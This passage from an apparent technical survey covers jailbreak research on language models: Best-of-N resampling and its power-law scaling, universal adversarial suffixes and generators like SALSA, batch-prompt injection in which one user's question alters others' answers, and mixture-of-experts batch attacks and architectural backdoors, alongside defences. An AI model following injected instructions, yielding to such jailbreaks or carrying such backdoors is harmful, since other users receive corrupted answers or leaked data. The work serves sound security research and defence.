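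They tested this on 159 HarmBench requests and read every reply the judge flagged to remove false positives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the plain requests, 41% within 100 varied attempts and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% after 100 attempts, which cost about $9, and 89% after 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0% to 50%.

With 500 attempts per request, randomly varying the text produced 3.5 to 22 times as many successes as resending it unchanged, depending on the model. But when Hughes and colleagues resent the successful text prompts, they got a harmful reply only about 30% of the time. Best-of-N therefore works by making many attempts that are each unlikely to succeed, whereas a search like GCG can find a string worth reusing.

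The two approaches also combine well. Hughes and colleagues put the same prefix in front of every request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made up of 100 sample exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. The prefix alone worked on 6.3% of requests. With random changes to both the prefix and the request, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate fell from about 6,000 to 274. We would expect this from the formula, because even a small increase in $p$ saves many attempts when $p$ is tiny.

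### Why success follows a power law

Across many models, Hughes and colleagues found that success rates followed a simple curve:

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N)\approx aN^{-b}$$

This is a power law. When the success rate is high, the left side is roughly the share of requests for which the attack still fails. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 41% to 78% with a hundredfold increase in attempts. That gives a $b$ of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the left side roughly in half.

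The slow decline is puzzling, because the chance that all attempts fail on any one prompt, $(1-p)^k$, falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed with Hughes and colleagues' data that individual prompts do behave exponentially. The power law appears only in the average. Four invented prompts show how this can happen:

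| Chance of success per attempt | Still resisting after 1 | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.05% | 99.95% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| Average | 86% | 64% | 39% | 15% |

Each row collapses quickly once its time comes, but the average falls slowly because every tenfold increase in attempts mostly deals with one more prompt. After $k$ attempts, nearly all the remaining failures are prompts whose $p$ is below about $1/k$. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how many very hard prompts there are. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of prompts near $p=0$ is $Cp^{\,b-1}$, then for large $k$

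$$-\log(\text{ASR@}k)\approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant that depends only on $b$. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a true power law requires this pattern of hard prompts. The explanation accounts for an exception in the data too. Success on Llama-3-8B rose faster than any power law, and every one of its prompts had given way within the available attempts, so there was no tail of very hard ones to slow the average down.

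Hughes and colleagues found direct evidence that the difficulty of an attack depends partly on the request. They ranked requests by how many attempts each one took and compared the rankings between models. The correlations were typically 0.6 to 0.8, but 0.3 to 0.5 for a version of Llama-3 with circuit breakers, a type of training that disrupts a model's internal activations when it begins to produce harmful content.

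### Forecasting from a small number of attempts

If difficulty follows a regular pattern, testers can estimate the effect of thousands of attempts without making them. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the $p_j$ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. One of its two parameters, $\alpha$, controls how many prompts are very hard. They estimate it from $n$ attempts per prompt and predict

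$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For example, if 30% of prompts still resist after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, about 12% should resist after 1,000. In the experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with about 12 points for a simple baseline.

An attack that succeeds less often on the first attempt can succeed more often over many. Feng and colleagues found that random changes to the text started behind ADV-LLM against GPT-4.1-mini but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt. Two versions of JUMP also changed places on Llama-2, as judged by Llama Guard. The version without handwritten templates succeeded 26.0% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12.5% for JUMP++, but after ten attempts JUMP++ was ahead by 50.0% to 47.1%. Comparing attacks or defences on a single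 attempt can therefore rank them wrongly for an attacker who makes many.

Biroli (2026) disputes the power law in *Escaping Alignment* and instead models the difficulty of prompts with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Very hard prompts are then rarer than a power law requires, and $b$ slowly increases with more attempts. Biroli's curve fits tests on open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, including extrapolations from at most 100 variations to 10,000. Most of those tests added noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which a user cannot do, but a check that changed characters in the prompt gave similar results. If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to a small test will tend to underestimate the success of a large attack. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the models that proved easiest to jailbreak.

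*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that injecting adversarial text into the prompt can change the growth in attack success over repeated attempts from polynomial, as in a power law, to exponential. Biroli suspects that the change comes from the size of the test sets. Any finite set has a hardest prompt, and once only that prompt is left, the average failure rate has to fall exponentially, as it does for a single prompt. This is a fair objection to a curve measured on a few hundred prompts, but the injected text could still have a real effect, perhaps by making the very hard prompts easier to attack.

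### One string against fifty

These curves describe an attacker who can keep making random attempts. With a fixed set of strings, once all of them have failed on a request, the attacker can only resend them and hope for a different reply. Even so, a modest set can help the attacker a great deal.

Huang and colleagues tried 50 GCG strings on 50 requests. They also made 50 strings with their refusal-direction penalty, each for a single AdvBench request, using Llama-3. They tested these strings on other models with 200 HarmBench requests. An attacker with one string uses whichever of the 50 worked best on the AdvBench requests.

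| Model | One string | Any of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 83% |
| o1-mini | 43% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 58% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 25% | 65% |

The gain from using many strings is largest where the single string is weakest, partly because there is more room to improve. But the strings overlap heavily in the requests they succeed on. Fifty independent strings with a success rate of only 2.1% each would reach 65%, and here the best one alone reached 25%. Most of the set's success on the model with circuit breakers comes from a small number of strings or from a set of fairly easy requests.

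The quality of the best string matters less when an attacker has many strings. On o3-mini, an early reasoning model, Huang and colleagues' best string worked on 66% of AdvBench requests, compared with 40% for the best string from an attack called SCAV. With 50 strings each, Huang and colleagues' attack succeeded on 78% and SCAV on 80%. But more strings don't help if they are all bad. Fifty ordinary GCG strings from Llama-3 succeeded on 70% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the best single string succeeded on 20%. On GPT-4o, the 50 strings together did no better than the best one, at 2%, and on o3-mini they failed on every request.

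Zou and colleagues had already seen the benefit of a stock in 2023, with only three suffixes and 388 requests:

| Model | Best single suffix | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The right-hand column probably includes a fourth attempt, in which Zou and colleagues joined the three suffixes into one long one. The column's figure for Claude 1 is above 42.8%, the most that the separate suffixes could have covered even if no two had worked on the same request. The long suffix worked on 79.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, but it could not replace separate attempts on every model. It worked on only 24.2% of requests to GPT-4 and 14.4% to PaLM 2, both below the best single suffix. GPT-4 often failed to interpret the request and replied with a clarifying question.

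### Learning which string to try

An attacker targeting a closed model cannot rank strings by the victim's loss, as JUMP does, but can learn from the model's replies. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) treats choosing a jailbreak as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler tries several machines, then plays the ones that have paid out more often while occasionally testing the others. Here each machine is a jailbreak from a fixed collection.

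Learning helps most when good jailbreaks are scarce. In one test, the researchers removed the 60 most successful jailbreaks and left the attacker with the worst ten. Averaged over 15 target models, choosing among those ten at random succeeded about 20% of the time, while three learning methods reached about 50%. An attacker therefore doesn't need white-box access to use a set of jailbreaks efficiently. But the method needs feedback, so the attacker must send some prompts that fail.

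### Generators that produce new strings

A fixed set of adversarial strings runs out, and making each new one with GCG is slow. AmpleGCG (Liao and Sun, 2024) was an early answer to both problems. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) describes how Liao and Sun collected suffixes that had worked and trained a language model to produce more of them. The user gives the model a harmful request, and it returns many candidate suffixes without running a new search. A successor, AmpleGCG-Plus, needed fewer candidates to reach a high success rate.

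SALSA generates suffixes without using the request at all. It is a variational autoencoder that Rajput and Subramanyam trained on 1,686 suffixes from the collection Ben-Tov and colleagues released. About three quarters of these came from attacks on Gemma-2-2B, and the rest from attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. During training, an encoder turns each suffix into a short list of numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the suffix from them. Training also pushes the numbers towards a standard bell curve, so that the attacker can later draw random numbers from that curve and use the decoder to turn them into new suffixes.

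For a suffix $s$, let $J(s)$ be the chance that it works on a randomly chosen request. This is universality over a whole population of requests instead of one test set. The success of a source of suffixes $r$ is the average of $J$ over the suffixes it produces:

$$\text{Succ}(r)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim r}\,[J(s)]$$

If $p_A$ is the training collection and $p_\theta$ the generator, then

$$\big|\text{Succ}(p_\theta)-\text{Succ}(p_A)\big|\ \leq\ \|p_\theta-p_A\|_{\text{TV}}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s}\big|p_\theta(s)-p_A(s)\big|$$

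The right side is the total variation distance, which measures how differently the two sources distribute their suffixes. Suppose the collection has two suffixes in equal numbers, one that works on 80% of requests and one that works on 20%, and the generator produces them 60% and 40% of the time. The distance is 0.1, so the average success rates can differ by at most 10 points. They are 50% for the collection and 56% for the generator.

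The bound is correct, but it explains little about SALSA. The training collection gives zero probability to every suffix outside it. If 90% of the generator's suffixes are new, the distance is at least 0.9, and the bound allows the generator to be almost useless or almost perfect. The method is meant to produce new suffixes, so evidence that it works has to come from experiments.

In those experiments, Rajput and Subramanyam drew 100 suffixes for each of 100 AdvBench requests and counted a request as a success if at least one of its suffixes worked, according to a judge model.

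| Victim model | AmpleGCG-Plus | SALSA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 99% | 96% |
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 1%, or 22% with extra source models | 45% |

SALSA took 0.041 seconds to generate the suffixes for one prompt, compared with 3.46 seconds for AmpleGCG-Plus and 367 seconds for GCG, mostly because its decoder is a small network. These times exclude the original searches that produced the training suffixes. They also exclude the victim model's replies and the judging, which an attacker making 100 attempts has to wait for.

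The victim models were released in 2022 (GPT-3.5), 2023 (the three open models) and 2024 (GPT-4o), so the 45% cannot be used to predict how well such suffixes would work on the leading closed systems of late 2026. Rajput and Subramanyam also tested three newer open models, the largest of them the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, and succeeded on every request. This suggests that more recent safety training is not enough by itself to stop 100 attempts. The closed models in the other experiments in this section are also at least a year old.

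How SALSA's success depends on the number of attempts can be checked against the simple formula. The lower row assumes independent attempts that each succeed 5% of the time, the rate observed on Llama-2-13B with one suffix per request:

| Suffixes per request | 1 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed success | 5% | 48% | 73% | 80% | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| Formula | 5% | 54% | 72% | 83% | 92% | 98% | 99% |

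The 5% is a rough estimate from only 100 attempts, but the prediction fits well up to about 35 suffixes. Beyond that, the observed rate falls below the prediction, as expected if a few requests are much harder than the rest. SALSA's attempts overlap less than JUMP's because SALSA draws new suffixes for every request.

This curve is consistent with two explanations. Rajput and Subramanyam conclude that success is spread across many individually weak suffixes, but a generator that produced an excellent universal suffix once in every 20 draws, and useless ones otherwise, would give the same numbers. The second explanation is a real possibility, given the earlier evidence that a small minority of GCG strings are highly universal. It would matter to an attacker, who could find the excellent suffixes once and reuse them. Measuring $J(s)$ for a few hundred generated suffixes would distinguish between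 the two explanations.

Rajput and Subramanyam also tested whether the generator improves on its training data by instead drawing 100 suffixes at random from the collection for each request. This worked on 32% of requests to GPT-4o, more than AmpleGCG-Plus achieved with its extra source models. The generator worked on 45%, but each test used 100 requests, and a simple comparison suggests that a gap this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the two methods were equally effective. Most of the attack's strength on GPT-4o therefore seems to come from the collection, which an attacker can use without training a generator.

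## Batch prompts: one hostile question among several in the same prompt

Most of the attacks described so far put one request in each prompt. A batch prompt contains several questions, and a hostile instruction in one of them can change the answers to the rest.

### Why applications combine questions

Applications often send the same long text with every question, such as instructions, worked examples or a document that the questions are about. Model providers usually charge by the token, so an application that asks 1,000 questions separately pays for this shared text, called the prefix, 1,000 times. Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023), in *Batch Prompting*, proposed putting several questions after a single copy. If the prefix has $P$ tokens, and each question and its answer together have $q$, then in a batch of $n$ questions

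$$\text{tokens per question}=\frac{P}{n}+q$$

Suppose the prefix consists of 12 worked examples, each as long as one question and its answer. A question asked alone then uses 13 units of text. In a batch of six, the questions share the prefix, so each uses 12/6 + 1 = 3 units, less than a quarter as much. Cheng and colleagues measured savings of up to five times with batches of six. With the best batch size for each of ten test sets, the change in accuracy ranged from −4.0 to +3.0 percentage points.

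Speed is another reason to batch prompts. *Low-Latency Semantic Processing with Optimal Prompt-Level Batching* (Qu, Madden and Li, 2026) found that each call to a commercial model has a fixed delay, often of about a second, however short the text. Packing many texts into each call made processing up to 14 times faster across five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Batching also makes reasoning models write shorter chains of thought, according to *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025).

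### Why question 3 can change answer 1

A batch prompt joins the prefix and the questions into one text, and the model replies with one text containing all the answers:

$$\text{Prefix}\,\|\,q_1\,\|\,q_2\,\|\cdots\|\,q_n\;\longrightarrow\; r_1\,\|\,r_2\,\|\cdots\|\,r_n$$

The application numbers the questions, asks the model to number its answers, and splits the reply at the numbers. Each user should get an answer that depends only on the prefix and their own question. But the model chooses the first answer according to

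$$p(r_1\mid \text{Prefix}\,\|\,q_1\,\|\,q_2\,\|\cdots\|\,q_n)$$

The model conditions each answer on all the questions in the prompt. Attention carries information forward, and every question comes before every answer, so question 3 can influence answer 1 as directly as question 1 can. The question numbers are also tokens, and they help the model match answers to questions, but they don't prevent one question from influencing the answer to another. An altered first answer can also affect the second, because the model's earlier answers become part of the input for later ones.

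For example, a tutoring service might put five pupils' arithmetic questions into one prompt. The third pupil adds a sentence saying that every answer must be doubled. The first pupil, who asked for 20 + 15, is told 70. The third pupil has not seen the other questions, so the sentence has to work on any question. In goal hijacking, attackers used optimised suffixes to work across different prompts, but in a batch prompt ordinary English is often enough.

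### The BatchSafeBench test

Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, measured this weakness with a benchmark called BatchSafeBench. They took 200 school-level arithmetic problems and 200 reading-comprehension questions and grouped them into 80 batches of five. They also used GPT-4o to draft attack instructions and kept 150 of them:

- 50 content attacks, which add something to every answer, such as an advertisement or a link to a phishing site
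- 50 reasoning attacks for arithmetic, which change the working or the result, for instance by making every number negative
- 50 reasoning attacks for reading comprehension, which might scramble the words of every answer

The study paired each batch with the 100 instructions that suited it and added each one to a randomly chosen question in the batch, which gave 8,000 test prompts. GPT-4o judged how many of the five answers had changed as instructed, and it agreed with human reviewers 98.5% of the time.

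The first column of results below shows the attacks' average success rate with no defence. The other two show the results when the prompt told the model to treat the questions separately, first against the same attacks and then against attackers who tried to cancel that instruction.

| Model | No defence | Told to separate questions | Attacker tries to cancel the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 46.2% | 80.9% |
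| GPT-4o-mini | 93.2% | 52.8% | 84.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.8% | 55.4% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.0% | 49.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (100 prompts) | 96.8% | 85.7% | 91.5% |

Reasoning attacks cut GPT-4o's accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 92.0% to 24.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 96.2% to 38.4%. Much of this drop came from the models following the attack's instructions rather than being confused by them. In one example, GPT-4o worked out the right answer, 110, then squared it as instructed and reported 12,100. Content attacks had little effect on arithmetic but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on reading comprehension from 88.7% to 79.9%. Yue and Yao traced such errors to instructions that made the model write an unrelated phrase before answering.

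The rates without a defence probably overstate how badly the models behaved. One of the five answers belongs to the attacker's own question, so a model that kept the questions separate could still score 20%. Many of the instructions are also harmless, such as ending every answer with an exclamation mark. Following an instruction about "every answer" would be correct if one person had sent all five questions, and these prompts did not tell the model that the questions came from different people.

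The results with the separating instruction are therefore more informative. When told to treat the questions as coming from different users, Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost stopped following the attacks, but GPT-4o still followed them in nearly half of its answers.

Yue and Yao suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The two GPT-4o models and DeepSeek-R1 fit that idea, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate model on arithmetic, had a lower attack success rate than Llama-3-70B. Seven models are too few to establish a trend.

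### What makes an attack more or less likely to work

The attack worked best in the first question of the batch, and better in the last question than in the middle. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its success rate was up to 27 percentage points higher at the beginning than in the middle. The success rates in the table already come from random positions, so a service would not lower them by shuffling the questions to stop attackers from choosing a position.

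Larger batches gave little protection. Going from five questions to ten lowered the average attack success rate by less than one point on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by between four and five points on the two smallest models. The larger batch also puts more users at risk, since one hostile question can spoil nine other users' answers instead of four.

The wording mattered much more. When the researchers made the content attacks insert hateful statements instead of the original text, the success rate fell from about 91% to 30.9% on GPT-4o and from about 71% to 10.1% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the models refused to answer some of these batches. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception, with an attack success rate of 95.1%, although the researchers reached it through a cloud service whose content filter may not have been working properly. Safety training apparently helped the models recognise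 offensive text, but not one user's attempt to control another user's answer with inoffensive text, such as a phishing link.

### Detecting a hostile batch from the model's activations

Yue and Yao also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's last-layer activation at the last token of the prompt to detect whether the batch contains an attack. A service could then answer the questions in any batch the probe flags one at a time.

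| Model | Accuracy on attack instructions used in training | Accuracy on new attack instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.1% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 92.1% |

The right-hand column is closer to real use, because a service cannot know in advance what attackers will write. Llama's 93.2% in that column is uncertain. Its four separate scores on new instructions average 94.3% and are identical to Qwen's on familiar ones, so one set is probably a copying error. The benchmark has only 80 different clean batches, too few to measure false alarms well. But a false alarm does little harm, since the service only loses the saving on that batch.

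A missed attack is more serious, and an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until the probe misses it. Yue and Yao did not test attacks designed to fool the probe. An application that uses a closed model through an API cannot read the model's activations, so only its provider could use this defence.

To find out how the hostile instruction affects the other answers, the researchers tested Llama-3.2-3B on pairs of prompts that differed by one token. In the hostile version the instruction applied to every answer, and in the harmless version it applied only to its own. While running the hostile version, they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from the harmless version. Doing this to any one of a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, made the model much more likely to move on to the next answer without adding the attacker's text. These heads attended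 almost entirely to the attack instruction. The analysis used only five instructions and 100 batches, and switching the heads off might also stop the model from following instructions it should follow.

### A related weakness in newer models

BatchSafeBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so we cannot infer from its figures how often the leading models of late 2026 would follow such instructions. *Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models from early 2026 and found a different problem with batch prompts. It studied a jailbreak in which a single user hides a harmful question among harmless ones to get it answered. This attack does not affect anyone else's answers.

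GPT-5.3-Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash refused all 100 JailbreakBench requests when asked directly. When each request was placed in a batch with harmless questions, the attack succeeded on 52%, 66% and 53% of the requests, respectively. The batch prompts also contained instructions that discouraged refusal. When the harmful question was sent with those instructions but without the other questions, the attack worked on only 1% of requests to the GPT and Claude models, so the batch was essential to the attack.

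Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B suggest a reason. Kim and colleagues trained one probe to detect harm at the harmful question and another to detect it at the end of the whole prompt. The first probe gave a 91% probability of harm. The second gave 85% with two questions in the batch but only 17% with ten. The model still represented the question as harmful, but less of that information reached the position where it starts its answer. Adversarial suffixes have a similar effect, though perhaps for a different reason. They draw attention away from the request, whereas in the batch experiments the model attended more to the harmful question when the attack succeeded than when it failed.

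Filters outside the model had the same difficulty. Llama Guard 4 detected 92% of the harmful questions when they appeared alone but only 27% in batches of nine. An application that builds the batch itself can avoid this by checking each question before adding it, but that is harder when the user has written the whole batch.

Training on batches helped much more. Kim and colleagues used preference optimisation on 500 batches, each with one harmful question. The attack's average success rate fell from 41.3% to 0.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 28.3% to 0.3% on Phi-4. Accuracy on arithmetic problems changed by at most 2.3 points. They did not test attacks adapted to the new training. The training taught the models to refuse harmful questions, so it might not help against BatchSafeBench's instructions, most of which are harmless in themselves.

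### How common the practice is, and keeping authors apart

The danger to other users depends on how often applications mix different users' text in one prompt, and the evidence on this conflicts. Qu and colleagues report that most database systems that use language models to filter or label text put one document in each prompt, partly because designers fear that documents will interfere with each other. *Factorized and Vectorized Execution* (2026) describes packing several rows into one call as the normal method, and names some of the same systems. A product with "batch" in its name doesn't necessarily combine requests in one prompt. In OpenAI's *Batch API*, each line of the uploaded file is a separate request, so the requests may share hardware but not a prompt.

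At least one large provider now offers batch prompting as a product feature. Sivakumar and Khadilkar (2026) announced in *AlloyDB AI Functions* that Google's AlloyDB database can send the instructions once for a whole batch of rows, which made it up to 2,400 times faster in internal tests. The feature is off by default, according to Google Cloud's *Accelerate performance for queries with AI functions*, which uses the example of deciding whether restaurant reviews are positive. Yue and Yao did not test any deployed system, so it is unknown whether a hostile instruction in one review would change AlloyDB's verdicts on the others.

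The simple remedy is to put each person's text in a separate prompt, so that an attacker can spoil only their own answer. This can still keep some of the savings from batching, because serving software can store the computation for a shared prefix and reuse it across prompts. Each call still has a fixed delay, but an application can make many calls at once if its rate limit allows.

The rule has to cover everyone who wrote text in the prompt, as well as the person who sent it. A restaurant owner who analyses 20 reviews is one user, but the prompt contains text from 20 strangers. Some tasks also require the model to read different people's text together. *Implementing Semantic Join Operators Efficiently* (Trummer, 2025) puts batches of rows from two tables into one prompt so that the model can find matching pairs. The older method checks one pair per prompt, which costs much more and still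 lets the text in one row influence how the model judges the other.

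## Serving batches: when one user's request changes another user's answer

Even when each person's text has its own prompt, the same chip usually processes the prompts at the same time, and in some models this lets one request affect another.

### Why providers process requests together

To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and for a single request this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Suppose fetching takes 10 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.1 milliseconds per request. Producing one token for each of 16 requests then takes about 162 milliseconds one after another but under 12 together, because the chip fetches the weights only once. Serving software therefore runs the model on a serving batch of requests at once and sends each user their own part of the output.

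Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* that batching requires isolation, meaning that no request may influence the result of another. In a dense model, where every token passes through all the weights, requests are mathematically isolated because attention combines tokens only within one prompt and the other steps handle each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model can allow one request to affect another.

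### Experts with a limited number of places

A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, write the output for a token $z$ as

$$\mathrm{MoE}(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i(z)\,e_i(z)$$

where $e_i$ is one of $n$ experts and $g_i(z)$ is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for all but the top $k$. The open model Mixtral-8×7B has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so a token passes through only 12.9 billion of the model's 46.7 billion parameters.

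A router may send most of a batch to one popular expert and leave others idle. To avoid wasting computation and memory, many implementations limit how many tokens each expert accepts. For $B$ requests of $T$ tokens each, the limit is

$$B_e=\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{kCBT}{n}\right)$$

The slack $C$ sets how far an expert may exceed an equal share of the work. A batch of eight 12-token requests has 96 tokens. At two experts per token, they need 192 places, or 24 per expert if the load is even. A slack of 1.6 raises the limit per expert to 38.4, which rounds to 38.

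The usual router goes through the batch in order and assigns each token to its first-choice expert if there is room, then does the same for second choices. When an expert is full, the router either sends the token to another expert or drops it. A dropped token still enters the next layer, but without that expert's contribution.

A small example from Hayes and colleagues shows how this breaks isolation. Two requests have two tokens each, there are two experts with two places each, and all four tokens should go to expert 1:

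| Token, in batch order | Preferred expert | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Request 1, token 1 | Expert 1 | takes the first place |
| Request 1, token 2 | Expert 1 | takes the second place |
| Request 2, token 1 | Expert 1 | dropped |
| Request 2, token 2 | Expert 1 | dropped |

If request 2 came first in the batch, or shared the batch with a request that preferred expert 2, both of request 2's tokens would reach expert 1. The model would then process the same words differently and might give a different answer.

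Being first in the batch does not fully protect a request when each token goes to more than one expert. The router assigns all first choices before any second choices, so a later request's first choices can fill an expert that was the second choice for an earlier request's token.

### The buffer overflow attack

Hayes and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this. Standard Mixtral has no capacity limit, so they had to add one, giving each expert 38 places. They put eight requests in the batch. The last came from the victim and asked the model to solve 1+1, and the attacker controlled the other seven.

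The attack starts with random tokens in those seven requests. At each step it changes 35 of their 84 tokens at random, runs the batch and keeps the change if it reduces the correct answer's lead over the next most likely answer. At first, one expert held 37 tokens from the attacker and one from the victim. By step 60 the attacker's tokens filled all 38 places, and the router dropped the victim's token. That loss, and the changes it caused in later layers, made "1" the most likely answer instead of "2".

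The model was a base model, not trained to follow instructions. Before the attack it gave the right answer, "2", a probability of only 25.9% and "1" about 20%, so a small disturbance was enough to change its answer.

The attack also stopped working when experts had more room. The middle column below applies the capacity formula to each slack value that Hayes and colleagues tried:

| Slack $C$ | Places per expert | Wrong answer? |
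|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 | yes |
| 1.6 | 38 | yes |
| 2.0 | 48 | no |
| 2.4 | 58 | no |
| 3.2 | 77 | no |
| 4.0 | 96 | no |

At a slack of 4, every expert has room for the whole batch, so the limit has no effect. The unmodified Mixtral behaves the same way, and Hayes and colleagues confirmed that the attack fails on it.

Hayes and colleagues call the work a proof of concept in a toy setting, and its assumptions are strong. The attacker chooses the order of the batch, is always in the same batch as the victim and sees the probabilities for the victim's answer. A real attacker would rarely know the victim's prompt, so the hostile requests would have to work on prompts they were not made for, as a universal suffix does. They tried the finished requests alongside two other simple sums. The model got one of them wrong, and the probability of the right answer fell by less than 2% for both. They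 acknowledge that two similar prompts are only anecdotal evidence.

In a second experiment, the attacker targeted an expert in the first layer instead of an answer. Each expert had 20 places for tokens, and this one initially processed six of the victim's 12 tokens. Within 28 steps, the attacker had pushed out all six. The attack required white-box access. The result suggests that an attacker could try to block an expert that matters for a whole type of task, though the experiment did not measure the effect on answers.

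### Removing the dependency

The only complete remedy Hayes and colleagues give is to remove the capacity limit, or to set it to the number of tokens in the batch. Each token then goes to the experts that score highest for it, whatever else is in the batch, but the provider has to accept uneven loads and some wasted computation and memory.

Their other suggestions make the attack harder without ruling it out:

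- allow more slack, so that an attacker needs more tokens to fill an expert
- shuffle the batch, so that an attacker can't keep the victim last
- choose experts at random in proportion to the router's weights, so that an attacker can't predict which ones to fill

For sensitive requests, a provider could also run the batch twice in different orders and investigate when the answers differ greatly, though this would double the computation. The random search failed against each of the three measures, but it was a weak search, and Hayes and colleagues expect gradient-based methods to do better. Shuffling a batch of eight would still put the victim last one time in eight, which might be enough for an attacker who doesn't care whose answer goes wrong.

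### Reading another user's prompt

If one request can affect how another is processed, the effect may also reveal something about the other request. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* for expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch until it is full. Whether an expert accepts a token therefore always depends on the scores of the other tokens in the batch.

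The attacker guesses the next token of the victim's prompt and puts the guess in a request of their own. The attacker's other requests fill an expert until one place is left. If the guess is right, it has the same score as the victim's token, and their order in the batch decides which one gets the place. The attacker runs the batch in both orders and checks whether the output for their own request changes in the expected way, so they never need to see the victim's output.

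Yona and colleagues tested this attack on the first two layers of Mixtral, after replacing its router and rounding its scores to make ties more likely. The secrets were 1,000 common English words, spelled letter by letter, and the attack recovered 996 of them completely. It needed about 100 queries to the target model per letter.

Guessing was easy because there were only 27 possible characters. Mixtral's full vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, which would require about 1,200 times as many guesses, although a language model could propose the likely ones first. The attacker also has to work out from the output which experts processed a token, and each extra layer of eight experts multiplies the possible combinations by 256. In addition, the attacker needs white-box access, control over the order of the batch, and the ability to resend the victim's prompt in it repeatedly. Yona and colleagues conclude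 that the attack is not currently feasible against real systems.

### Backdoors in the architecture

Both attacks exploit a feature that designers added for efficiency. Küchler and colleagues instead consider an attacker who deliberately breaks the isolation between users' requests by adding a backdoor to the model before a provider installs it. The backdoor does nothing until a request contains a secret trigger. It changes the model's sequence of operations rather than its weights, so it can work in dense models too.

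Once triggered, the backdoor can copy another user's output into the attacker's reply or replace the output the other user receives. Both attacks succeed every time, because the altered model only has to move data within the batch. A third version pushes the victim's activations in a chosen direction, much as adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse. With the best choice of layer, it made three small models apologise and decline on all the test texts, up from 0–29% without it.

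The attacker has to get the altered model into use. Küchler and colleagues think this is most likely when third parties convert or fine-tune a model and repost it on a public site. Even then, the attacker can't choose whose requests share the batch, so the attack endangers users in general more than a chosen person.

One proposed defence checks a model file before anyone runs it. Each user in the batch gets a number, and the checker tracks every value through the model's operations, recording the lowest- and highest-numbered users whose data could have influenced it. A value that depends only on user 3 has the label (3, 3), and one that mixes data from users 3 and 7 has (3, 7). If any part of user 3's output has a label other than (3, 3), the model fails the check. Storing only two numbers per value makes the check practical for large batches, and the slowest models took less than 30 minutes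 to check.

Küchler and colleagues ran the check on 1,680 model files from the hosting site Hugging Face. It proved 361 isolated, found leaks in 269, and did neither for the other 1,050. The method needs arrays of known size and a rule for every operation, and each proof covers only one input size.

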